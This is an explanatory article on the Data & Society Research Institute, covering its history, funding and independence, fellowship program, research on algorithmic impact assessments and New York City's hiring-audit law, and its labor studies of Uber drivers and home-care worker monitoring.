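# Data & Society: A Research Institute on the Social Consequences of Data and AI

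## Founding, funders and fellows

Data & Society Research Institute is a nonprofit research and policy organization in New York. It studies how data-driven technology, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and institutions, mostly through interviews and fieldwork, and uses the findings to argue for policy. The technology scholar danah boyd, who writes the name in lower case, founded it in 2013. The institute spends a little under $7 million a year, and its *Annual Report* for 2025 lists 46 staff and researchers.

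Data & Society uses two terms throughout its work. Sociotechnical research studies a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system. A sociotechnical study of software that ranks job applicants, for instance, would examine the code, the recruiters who read the rankings and the discrimination law they work under. Algorithmic accountability means requiring those who build or use an automated system to explain its effects to someone who can impose consequences. A company that publishes principles for its own software does not meet that standard if nobody outside the company can do anything when it breaks them.

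Data & Society's research topics have changed with the technology. In the late 2010s much of the work concerned online disinformation. Alice Marwick and Rebecca Lewis published *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* in 2017, and a Media Manipulation Initiative ran alongside programs on AI, health and labor (including research on Uber drivers). By 2025 Livia Garofalo, Briana Vecchione and Ranjit Singh were studying people who use chatbots for therapy and companionship, and in December they drew on that unfinished research in a comment to the US Food and Drug Administration. The same year Lana Swartz, Marwick and Kate Larson published *Scam GPT*, on generative AI's role in fraud and who is most at risk. A follow-up project will include interviews with young people involved in cryptocurrency, sports betting and similar activities, according to Data & Society's 2026 job advertisement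 *Post-Doctoral Fellow, AI-Enabled Scams as a Systemic Security Challenge*. Other researchers have studied how data centers affect nearby communities in Pennsylvania, Virginia and California. The institute has also long worked on audits and impact assessments of algorithms.

### Leadership

Data & Society was founded in 2013. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* gives that year and says the founding was supported by a gift from Microsoft. In December 2013 the institute was already advertising for its first fellows, who arrived in the summer of 2014. InfluenceWatch's *Data & Society*, a profile in an online directory of nonprofits, dates the founding to 2014, the year the institute obtained its tax exemption.

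boyd had worked at Microsoft Research, the company's research arm, since 2009 and kept that job while building the institute. In September 2017 Janet Haven became executive director. Haven was already the institute's director of programs and strategy and, as Data & Society noted in announcing the appointment, had earlier spent more than a decade at the Open Society Foundations, overseeing funding for work on technology and human rights. boyd remained president of the board for another five years. Data & Society (2022) then announced that Charlton McIlwain, a vice provost at New York University, would take over as president and that boyd would leave the board in March 2023. McIlwain still heads the board, and boyd is an adviser.

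boyd's day job has changed too. In a September 2026 interview with Hendrix (2026), in *The 'Jenga Politics' Threatening the US Census*, boyd named one post, a professorship of communication at Cornell University. The biography in Computer History Museum's *danah boyd* likewise has Cornell and no Microsoft position. The profile in Data & Society's *danah boyd* still has "partner researcher at Microsoft Research", but it also describes boyd's census book, published in 2026, as work in progress, so it is probably just out of date.

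Data & Society's *Janet Haven* lists two official advisory roles that Haven has held. From 2022 to 2025 Haven sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US executive branch, and chaired its working group on rights, trust and safety. In 2024 Haven became an expert adviser to the members of the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Haven has also put the institute's case to the US Senate.

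### Where the money comes from

The institute is funded almost entirely by charitable giving, though it describes itself as wholly funded that way. In the year to 31 May 2025, gifts made up $6.46 million of its $6.61 million revenue, and government grants about $71,000, according to the audited accounts in Data & Society's *Financial Statements*. Pay and benefits made up roughly 82% of spending.

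| | Year to May 2024 | Year to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5.86 million | $6.61 million |
| Expenses | $5.94 million | $6.67 million |
| Net assets at year end | $10.11 million | $10.05 million |
| Net assets free of donor restrictions | $5.67 million | $3.64 million |
| Share of revenue from three donors | 46% | 64% |

The budget nearly balances, and net assets of $10 million look comfortable for an organization this size. But the money that the institute can spend as it likes, shown in the fourth row, halved from $7.5 million in May 2023 to a little over six months of expenses two years later. Donors have tied the rest to particular purposes or later years. The restrictions on $2.47 million of that are looser, because it is for operations in future years and will become available as those years arrive.

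The 64% donor share probably overstates how much the institute depends on three donors in an ordinary year. Under accounting rules, the institute records an unconditional promise when the donor makes it, even if the cash will arrive over several years. One or two large multi-year awards can raise the share in a single year, and unpaid promises did rise from $2.49 million to $4.85 million over the period. But the previous year's share was also high, at 46%, and losing any one of the three donors could mean losing programs.

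Most of Data & Society's money comes from large American foundations. The yearly entries in its *Funder List* include the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Hewlett, Robert Wood Johnson and Kellogg foundations, along with the Open Society Foundations, Omidyar Network and Siegel Family Endowment, many of them repeatedly over a decade. MacArthur's sums are the easiest to follow. MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* lists grants totaling $4.76 million since 2014. The largest, made in 2024, is $1.4 million over three years for general operating support, which gives an institute the most freedom because it can be spent on any project or on rent.

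The biggest recent award came after the period the accounts cover. In May 2026 Data & Society (2026) announced $2 million from Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative that a coalition of philanthropies launched in October 2025. The grant pays for AI Civics, a two-year program led by the researcher Meg Young that aims to teach people how to influence local decisions about AI, such as those in schools and workplaces. The Digital Public Library of America is the first partner, and the institute wants to add labor organizations, faith groups and educators. The idea came from a series of public events with the New York Public Library in 2025. The grant averages about $1 million a year, equal to about 15% of the institute's 2025 revenue.

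### Independence

The institute lists independence among its values. It publishes its tax returns, its audited accounts and a list of donors of more than $10,000 going back to 2013. Since January 2020 it has also vetted every gift under a written policy. It turns down donors whose conduct clearly conflicts with its values, and donors whose money might appear to give them influence over its work. Staff consider what else the donor funds, what conditions come with the gift, and how visibly committed the donor is to diversity, equity and inclusion. The institute does not accept gifts from donors it cannot identify, but it will keep a donor's name from the public.

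That last allowance leaves a gap in disclosure. The funder list has an "Anonymous" entry for 2022, two years after the policy began. The list also gives no amounts, and the auditors do not name the three donors behind the 64%. Readers can therefore find out who most of the funders are and how concentrated the funding is, but not which funders gave the most. This is an odd omission for an institute that presses companies to open their systems to inspection, and it would be easy to fix.

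The only funders listed for 2013 are Microsoft Corporation and Microsoft Research, so all of Data & Society's money came from Microsoft at the start. The company made its last grant in 2017, but it employed boyd throughout a nine-year board presidency that continued for five years after the grants stopped. Microsoft staff also held fellowships. The first class that Data & Society announced included Lani Cossette, a senior attorney in Microsoft's Office of Industry Affairs, who planned to interview entrepreneurs building privacy-protective alternatives to targeted advertising. This was a convenient topic for a Microsoft lawyer, because targeted advertising mattered much more to Google and Facebook than to Microsoft. The second class included Frank Torres, Microsoft's director of consumer affairs, who worked on data-driven discrimination.

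In the institute's first years, Microsoft was represented among its funders, its fellows and, through boyd, its leadership, though this is not evidence that Microsoft altered a finding. The institute's position is better today, as no employee of a large technology company sits on the 2025 board, whose members include the head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. However, the published criteria do not ban corporate money outright, and the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab is listed among the funders for 2024. People with industry jobs also remain in the wider network. The institute's affiliates have included a scientist at Intel Labs and a contractor for Microsoft's AI ethics group (Data & Society, 2023).

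Scholars have begun to study how such ties affect research. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that the companies that regulators might want to restrain also generate and control the data researchers need. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) summarizes later work by the same researchers, who found that nearly a third of social media studies had undisclosed industry ties and that industry-linked studies were more likely to focus on particular topics. Neither work is about Data & Society, which compares fairly well because it names its corporate funders and because interviews and fieldwork depend much less on data that a company can withhold. However, the finding about topics applies to money from any source.

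Foundations, too, can steer research through the choice of subject. In 2014 MacArthur gave the institute $400,000 to examine "intelligent systems", meaning software that exercises judgment in place of human managers, in fields such as medicine, finance and transportation. Tim Hwang's fellowship that year was on the same subject and covered many of the same fields. The institute may well have proposed the topic itself, but a topic that no foundation liked would have been harder to fund. Some people also move between funders and the institute. Haven, for example, used to work for the Open Society Foundations, which were already funding the institute in 2014. Screening donors for shared values will keep out a company trying to buy goodwill, but it will also tend to select donors who already agree with the institute.

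The institute is independent in this sense, but it is no longer neutral. In 2016 MacArthur described it as working for informed debate "instead of taking a particular position on the issues it researches". The 2025 annual report sets an advocate's goal of moving power from the technology industry and "tech oligarchs" to communities and movements. That goal makes industry capture less of a worry than it was in 2014, but it gives readers more reason to check whether researchers looked as hard for evidence that a technology helped people as for evidence that it harmed them.

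InfluenceWatch, which the conservative Capital Research Center runs, calls the institute a left-of-center think tank that "promotes censorship of online speech" and attends almost exclusively to misinformation from the far right. The left-of-center label is fair, given the institute's own language about equity and "tech justice." The censorship charge is weaker. It rests mainly on a January 2017 essay by Marwick, who argued that defending free speech above all other values may help white nationalists and that the United States could learn from the approach of countries such as Canada. The essay is one author's view of speech law, though Marwick is now the institute's director of research. To support the complaint about one-sided attention, InfluenceWatch cites the 2017 report by Marwick and Lewis. Whether that focus was biased depends on where manipulation was coming from at the time, and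 InfluenceWatch offers no count.

### The fellows program

The fellowship program began with an open call. UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Data and Society Research Institute* (2013), a job listing from that December, reproduces it in full. The institute wanted eight to twelve fellows and would take academics, journalists, entrepreneurs, activists or "makers". Applicants sent a two-to-four-page project plan and a page on the resources they had and needed. The project could end in a white paper, an op-ed, a public event or a piece of technology, so long as it reached a broad audience. Fellows would normally spend a year in Manhattan, in residence and full time, and join in weekly activities. Pay was negotiable and depended on what the institute could raise. The institute encouraged applicants to bring their own funding.

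The first class had twelve fellows, including Cossette, several academics, a librarian, an artist who made maps, an editor from the news site Quartz, and a nonprofit co-founder who wanted to work out a fairer future for online crowd workers. The terms were firmer by the second call. UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Data & Society Fellowship Program* puts the typical fellowship at about $30,000 in support, which some fellows took as a stipend and others as research help or event costs. The institute later reduced the residence requirement to one or two days a week and became more explicit about the program's purpose. In the 2017–18 call, which appears in UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *Fellows Program*, it discouraged applicants who wanted a year of "focused, independent research" and sought people who would carry their work outside their own field.

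Several fellows went on to shape the study of algorithms, though the fellowship contributed more to some fellows' work than to others'. Its contribution is clearest for Angèle Christin. Data & Society announced Christin's 2015–16 project as a comparison of how algorithms change the daily work of judges and journalists, and Christin published that comparison in 2017 as *Algorithms in Practice*. It showed that people in both professions often ignored or worked around the tools their managers had bought, which someone studying only the software would have missed. Christin now teaches at Stanford.

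Karen Levy, a fellow in both of the first two classes, was already working on a dissertation about electronic monitoring in American trucking before arriving. It became *Data Driven* (2022), a widely read book on surveillance at work. The institute gave Levy time and colleagues, but the idea did not originate there. The institute had a weaker connection to *Machine Bias* (May 2016), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Surya Mattu co-wrote the article with three others during a fellowship year at the institute, but Mattu's fellowship project was about the tracking of people and devices through radio signals such as Wi-Fi. *Machine Bias* did a great deal to start the public argument about fairness in algorithms.

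Seeta Peña Gangadharan joined the first class to study how to detect and respond to data-driven discrimination. She later helped lead Our Data Bodies, which asked residents of poor neighborhoods in three American cities how data collection affected them, and is now an adviser to the institute. Hwang later directed the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a joint Harvard and MIT effort that funded research in the field. The institute seems to have been good at picking people early. In 2014 it was bringing together sociologists, lawyers, engineers and reporters to study algorithms, when few other places were.

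The program no longer runs in that form. Data & Society's *Fellowships Program Redesign in 2019* (2019) explains that after five classes the institute suspended the open call to rethink the program, keeping only two or three places for faculty fellows. Data & Society (2020) announced two for 2020–21, and Data & Society (2022) announced another two for 2022–23, Lindsey Cameron and Christina Harrington. They were to spend ten months on race, technology and the state, and the institute counted theirs as the eighth cohort. Data & Society's *Our Network* gives a total of nine cohorts and describes the program as "currently on pause". A June 2026 version of that page, Data & Society's *Nuestra red*, has the same wording.

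The accounts are consistent with a pause but do not prove one. They list $30,000 for fellows in the year to May 2024 and no such line the year after. Over the same twelve months, however, the money that donors had set aside for "Fellowship" rose from $100,167 to $322,750, so donors were still funding fellowships of some kind. The institute now gives the title of fellow to some staff researchers. Its scams project advertised in 2026 for a postdoctoral fellow on $68,000 to $80,000 a year until May 2028, who will spend about 30% of the time on their own research and the rest on the institute's. Alexandra Mateescu, who has worked at the institute for a decade, holds a research fellowship named for a funder, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Cohort Year 2025-2026*.

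Affiliates now do part of what fellows used to do. They may join a funded project, write for the institute or speak at its events, and the institute reviews their status every year. Ten joined in October 2025, according to Data & Society (2025), including the computing historian Mar Hicks and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher critical of the ideologies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence. Affiliates need a nomination from a current staff member and approval from senior leadership, a much narrower route than the 2013 call, which anyone could answer.

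## Algorithmic accountability and AI audits

Data & Society's work on algorithmic accountability draws heavily on a 2019 conference paper, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Selbst, boyd and colleagues. At the time, computer scientists working on fairness were defining it mathematically and building software to satisfy those definitions. Selbst, boyd and colleagues called this a category error. They argued that fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, of which software is only one part.

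### Five traps

The paper describes five mistakes, which it calls traps. The framing trap is testing software without considering the people who will act on its output. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it was not built for, which can go wrong even between two court districts. The formalism trap is treating fairness as a formula. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* article had started a dispute of this kind. Its reporters showed that a risk score's error rates differed between groups, and the company behind the score replied that the score was equally accurate for them. Mathematics cannot settle which matters more. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how the people around it behave, and the solutionism trap is never asking whether the problem needs software.

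A risk score used before trial illustrates the framing trap. The software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and a judge who has seen the score decides whether to release the defendant. In a hypothetical example, the software recommends release for 70% of defendants in each of two groups, so it treats the groups equally when tested alone. The judge detains everyone the software flags and also overrules one in five of the release recommendations for the second group. The court therefore releases 70% of the first group and 56% of the second, although the software has not changed. A vendor's guarantee of equal treatment holds only if judges follow the recommendations, and they do so inconsistently, as Christin's research on courtrooms also suggested.

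The ripple effects are harder to quantify. Some judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, while others may resent a private company's intrusion into their work. At sentencing, a score that predicts reoffending informs only one reason for punishment, keeping dangerous people locked up. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons, including rehabilitation, and warn that judges may come to favor the one the score addresses.

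The paper contains no experiment, and its advice is reasonable but hard to follow, because no designer can model every judge, clerk and bail rule. The researchers concede this and suggest that designers include at least one social element, such as the judge, along with the software. That is workable, but it doesn't settle how a designer would know when they have included enough context.

### Impacts and harms

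If testing the software is not enough, one common proposal is an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of whom a system affects and how, made to inform decisions about its use. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), by Moss, Watkins and colleagues, looks at how five older kinds of impact assessment work, including those for the environment, city budgets and privacy.

The report's main distinction is between harms and impacts. A harm is something that happens to a person, while an impact is a measurement that institutions have agreed to use to hold someone responsible. In hiring, an applicant might be harmed by being unfairly denied a job, and the impact might be a difference in the software's error rates for men and women. Assessors and the institutions around them construct impacts by choosing what to measure, and a poor choice can leave out the harm altogether.

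In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. The consultants interviewed about 60 people and described effects on security, privacy and other rights, but they did not use the word "refugee" or acknowledge the genocide in their report. In a less severe case, consultants in Menlo Park, California, studied a proposed development in 2016 by converting its effects on schools, jobs and street safety into effects on the city's budget. The council got figures it could compare, but a child in an overcrowded classroom would have appeared in them only as a cost.

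Moss and colleagues found ten components in every type of assessment they examined, and described ways in which each can fail.

| Component | What has to be settled | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm gives the assessment authority | The law is too vague |
| Actors and forum | Who must explain the system, and to whom | A company answers only to itself |
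| Catalyzing event | What triggers an assessment | Exemptions let companies avoid it |
| Time frame | Whether it comes before or after launch, and how often | It comes too late to prevent harm |
| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy or jargon shuts people out |
| Public consultation | Whose views count as evidence | Officials listen and change nothing |
| Method | How assessors gather and compare evidence | A checklist misses real-world effects |
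| Assessors | Who does the work | They depend on the company's goodwill |
| Impacts | What to measure, and against what alternative | The measure omits some harms |
| Harms and redress | What injured people can do | They cannot report an unforeseen harm |

The report deliberately recommends no particular arrangement, on the grounds that the people involved have to work one out for each field. This makes it more useful for criticizing a proposed law than for drafting one.

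### The Methods Lab

In May 2023, Data & Society set up the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which Meg Young leads, to try algorithmic impact assessments in practice. Its three pilots covered a city government, a South African project supporting survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco.

San José, California, was testing computer vision software that could detect vehicles with people living in them. Residents were making thousands of calls a year about vehicles that looked abandoned, and the city wanted to know where to send homeless outreach teams, according to Governing. The city's chief information officer said the department was not sharing information with the police during the pilot. Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab took the plan to community organizations. The lab lists the criminalization of homelessness among the risks that participants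 in its pilots raised and that a technical audit would have missed. Such an audit could find the software accurate even if its use led to people being moved on.

Young and Kneese (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that a front-page newspaper article revealed the pilot while the assessment was still under way. The public reacted fiercely, and one advocacy group called the project dystopian. According to Data & Society's *Laboratorio de Métodos de Impacto Algorítmico*, the journalism helped to change the program's scope. Residents had already told the lab their concerns, but it is impossible to know whether the city would have acted on them without the article. Although Data & Society promotes impact assessments, the lab concluded that they risk becoming symbolic unless the press, a law or some other outside pressure backs them.

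The pilots led to Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition, a network of government agencies. It is for city staff who are considering an AI system but lack a large technical team. Staff first identify the groups the system is likely to affect and invite them through community organizations. Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI, then a second session about the system. In the hour of discussion, the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's session plan gives 15 minutes each to hopes, concerns and expectations, such as who may see the data and how long the city will keep it. Staff then analyze the answers and write a report, which the toolkit recommends publishing. The budget should cover interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and payments to the community organizations.

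This is cheap enough for a small city to do, and the pilots support the idea that people need no training in AI to predict how a system will affect them. But according to the toolkit, the process does not quantify the changes that a system brings about. It is a good version of public consultation, which is one of the ten components of impact assessment listed in *Assembling Accountability*. The agency that wants the software also runs the sessions and decides how to respond to them, so nobody outside the agency can stop the project. The lab's researchers seem to have recognized the problem. *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) explains why they had begun to think of the work as "impact engagement". That name was more accurate, but the toolkit's title unfortunately went back to "assessment".

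### New York City's hiring law

New York City took the opposite approach and required a numerical measure of bias. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for race and gender bias. They must also post the results online and notify applicants.

The number is an impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a résumé screener advances 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women. The ratio for women is 40 divided by 60, or 0.67. Federal regulators treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that the employer may have to justify. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software without breaking that law.

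Jacob Metcalf and Briana Vecchione of Data & Society worked on two studies of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For one of them, *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers in the fall of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

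The law makes it impossible to establish whether this is mass lawbreaking. A tool is covered only if its score or ranking is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules conclusions reached in other ways. That depends on how managers use the tool, and employers judge it for themselves, so two companies with identical software can reach opposite conclusions. An employer with nothing on its website may therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, be unaware of the law, or be withholding an audit. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. The sample also leaned toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

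Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports that auditors believed many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because the fine for one continuing violation tops out at about $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help a plaintiff win much more. The auditors were giving impressions rather than measurements, and people who sell audits have an interest in finding bias common. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if employers were publishing favorable results and withholding the rest.

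*Auditing Work* draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Auditors struggled to get data because the law applies to employers, but software vendors often hold the data and have no duty to share it. One client had no records of applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split. One auditor said it would be very easy to choose rows of data that produced "stellar results." The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor was. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, and others advised on fixing the tool or certified someone else's work. They also disagreed about whether giving advice compromised their independence. Two audits of the same tool might therefore not be comparable.

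The researchers concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits, and they partly blamed lobbying. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the wording that lets employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them, but industry wanted to keep it, and it stayed. Some of the researchers had tried to change the law themselves by submitting comments on the draft rules, as the institute did in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

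Later evidence from outside the institute, however, supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks. Cunningham and Witt (2026), who also write as lawyers advising employers, report significant gaps. The weakness is therefore partly in the city's administration as well as in the text of the law. The review does not establish how many employers are breaking the law.

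### Red-teaming

Chatbots brought a different kind of test called red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Data & Society has published two reports on it. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (2023), Sorelle Friedler and colleagues accepted that red-teaming works well where people already agree on what counts as a failure, and argued for using it alongside audits, impact assessments and other outside checks. Ranjit Singh and colleagues drew on interviews with practitioners and on public red-teaming events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which dealt more with cases where people disagree and with who decides which answers are harmful.

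A successful attack on an AI system proves that a failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. An unsuccessful attack may only mean that the testers lacked time or imagination. Finding out who later lost a job because of a hiring tool requires studying the employer, since testers can't learn this by typing prompts into the tool.

### Whether audits legitimize bad systems

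Some critics would object to all of these methods, arguing that checking a system makes it respectable. A facial recognition company can do better on an audit of error rates by recognizing minority faces more accurately, but if the police use the product to watch a minority neighborhood, the improvement makes the surveillance worse. Moss and colleagues similarly warn that such technology can do harm while working exactly as designed. An audit under New York's law could also make a harmful tool look respectable, because the law requires no figures on age or disability. A tool that rejected most older applicants could still have excellent ratios.

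Data & Society's best answer is the solutionism trap, which puts whether to use the technology before how to improve it. Participants in the Methods Lab's pilots asked whether automation suited the problem, but the toolkit only partly builds this in. It urges agencies to consult people as early as possible, but it is also offered for use during deployment and in a crisis, when the money is spent and refusal is unlikely. None of the discussion prompts is directly about whether the city should drop the project. Selbst adds in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that assessments depend on information that only a system's makers have, which gives them considerable control over the result.

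The objection is right about audits that lead to nothing beyond a published number, but it is much weaker where someone can act on the findings. An American agency that receives an environmental impact statement can reject or delay the permit, and abolishing the statements would probably not protect more rivers. Illinois has gone further than New York on hiring. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions. Enforcing such a ban takes evidence, and audits are one of the few ways to get it.

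### Influence on the field and on policy

The evidence of influence is clearest for the 2019 paper. Researchers cite it widely, and UNICEF's *Common traps to avoid when building AI systems* turns the traps into questions for software teams and credits the five authors. A computer science course at George Mason University also has lecture slides on the paper. Data & Society can claim only part of the credit, since three of the five authors worked elsewhere and boyd was also at Microsoft. The spread of the word "sociotechnical" in AI policy is weaker evidence, because Data & Society's own *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) traces the term to British sociologists, and people now use it to mean many different things.

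There is less evidence of influence on policy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the paper's authors, worked on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which set out principles for automated systems, and now sits on Data & Society's board. But he was at the University of Utah when the paper came out, and the *Blueprint* was not binding. In New York, where the institute took part in the rule-making, the rules kept the wording that civil society groups most wanted removed. The toolkit is too new to judge, and its makers are still asking agencies to tell them if they use it.

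*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why this is hard. It concludes from two case studies that research enters AI governance through working relationships with policymakers. People often tell researchers to "translate" their findings for policymakers, which implies that only clearer writing is missing. Three of the article's four authors work at Data & Society, so the institute is partly describing its own work, but the conclusion fits what happened with Venkatasubramanian. Relying on relationships also means that influence can disappear when an administration changes, and that much of it leaves no public trace for others to check.

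## Research on work and automated management

Data & Society's labor program, Labor Futures, mostly studies what happens to people once they are working. It became known for a study of Uber drivers, *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (2016), in which Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark examined how Uber directed hundreds of thousands of drivers it called independent without using foremen.

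Rosenblat, of Data & Society, and Stark, of New York University, followed five online forums for drivers from December 2014 to September 2015. They collected about 1,350 posts, emails and other items, and interviewed seven drivers at length. They also studied Uber's app design, advertisements and contracts. Microsoft Research, which also funded the institute at the time, paid for part of the work.

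### How Uber directed its drivers

Uber had live information on drivers, passengers and demand across a city, but drivers saw little of it. When a request arrived, a driver had about 15 seconds to accept it, without seeing the destination or the fare. Drivers could decline, but Uber expected them to accept 80% or 90% of requests and could remove them from the app for canceling unprofitable trips.

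In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber kept a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, so the driver got at most $3.20. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a driver is ten minutes and four miles from a passenger, and running the car costs 30 cents a mile. If the passenger wants to go one mile, which takes five minutes, the driver clears $1.70 for 15 minutes, or $6.80 an hour. If the passenger is going ten miles in 25 minutes and the trip pays the driver $16, the driver clears $11.80 for 35 minutes, or about $20 an hour. A driver who wanted at least $15 an hour would refuse the short trip if the app showed the destination. Because the app hides it, the driver can go only by the average, which is about $16 an hour if short and long trips are equally common, and so accepts both. Uber gets a driver for the short trip without paying more. Rosenblat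 and Stark acknowledge that hiding the destination also has a public benefit, because drivers cannot refuse passengers based on where they live.

Surge pricing influenced where and when people drove. Uber raised fares where requests exceeded the supply of cars, and showed those areas to drivers on a colored map. But the price depended on the passenger's location, so a driver could head for an area at 3.5 times the normal fare and receive a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers arrived that the surge disappeared. Uber also sent out predictions of high demand, worded much like its live measurements. Drivers who tried to log off got a message urging them to keep earning. Experienced drivers told newcomers not to chase the surge.

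Passengers supervised drivers by rating them from one to five stars, and a driver generally needed an average of about 4.6 to stay on the app. Passengers could not rate Uber separately, so dissatisfaction with the service could lower the driver's rating. To earn good ratings, drivers handed out bottled water and tried to guess who wanted to talk. Uber emailed them advice on what earned high ratings, and told a court that the advice was only a suggestion.

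Uber also offered some drivers a guaranteed hourly wage. To qualify, they typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour, which is close to working a shift. Rosenblat and Stark concluded that Uber had produced the equivalent of "a managed labor force." That seems right, because Uber controlled much of what happened during the hours drivers chose to work.

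### From ride-hailing to other workplaces

The term "algorithmic management" comes from a 2015 paper on Uber and Lyft by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues. It means using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. In a 2019 explainer, Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen of Data & Society gave an account of the practice that applied well beyond ride-hailing and listed five typical components. P2P Foundation's *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* reproduces the list.

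| Component | At Uber | In other work |
|---|---|---|
| Constant data collection | The app records every route | Home-care apps record workers' locations |
| Real-time response | Fares rise with demand | Delivery software adjusts daily routes |
| Automated decisions | Software matches drivers and riders | Software assigns restaurant shifts |
| Ratings in place of appraisals | Passengers give stars | Shops collect customers' scores |
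| Nudges and penalties | Messages discourage logging off | Home-care apps flag visits in the wrong place |

Ratings and nudges largely came from companies like Uber, but other practices on the list have different origins. Retailers, for example, were already using scheduling software when Rosenblat and Stark began their research. The explainer is best read as a description of practices that employers combine in different ways, and it has been useful for that purpose. Acas, the British public body that advises on workplace disputes, quotes the explainer's definition.

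Few workplaces are as automated as Uber. *Algorithmic Management*, an article in the Weizenbaum Institute's journal, cites a representative survey of Spain and Germany in which scheduling was the most common use of algorithmic management. Human managers usually remain involved. In Amazon's warehouses, for instance, they encourage or discipline workers when the software prompts them.

### Tracking home-care workers

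In home care, a system for managing workers can also restrict the people they look after. In 2016 Congress required states to electronically verify home visits paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Mateescu's *Electronic Visit Verification* draws on interviews with advocates, activists, and twenty workers and recipients of care.

Home care workers check in on an app several times a day. *Working against the Clock* (Mateescu, 2024) describes how some apps record workers' locations by GPS and verify their identities with biometrics. Some also require workers to be within a set boundary around the client's home when they clock in or out, and may flag a visit that ends elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* notes that some states flag every location outside the home, while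 others let people enter planned destinations in advance. It also cites a 2020 survey in which care recipients reported going out less for fear of breaking the rules.

Mateescu found that the monitoring made workers and clients feel like suspects, even though the program was meant to help disabled people live independently. She also found that states had designed the monitoring with a poor understanding of how care happens. Fraud is still a real problem, and federal investigators recovered $975 million in fraudulent home health claims between 2011 and 2015. Twenty interviews cannot show whether the apps prevent enough fraud to justify their use, but they do show harm that officials would have missed by counting only recovered money.

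### Generative AI and workers' data

In *Generative AI and Labor*, Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) applied the same approach to software that produces text, images and sound. They argued that the usual debate over whether AI will replace or assist workers leaves out how it changes the way employers value and control work. Some copywriters now earn less for rewriting AI drafts than they once did for similar writing, because clients think the copywriters contribute less. In call centers, companies use recordings of workers' conversations to generate scripts that direct those workers and to train chatbots that might replace them.

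The primer, which draws on other people's research and journalism, is strong on hidden labor but less reliable on what the technology can do. It called consumer chatbots a novelty, useful mainly for emails, tutoring and general queries, which is no longer true. It also takes its account of tacit knowledge, the know-how workers cannot easily put into words, from a call-center study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. That study's main result was favorable to AI, as an assistant helped workers resolve roughly 15% more problems an hour and the newest workers gained most.

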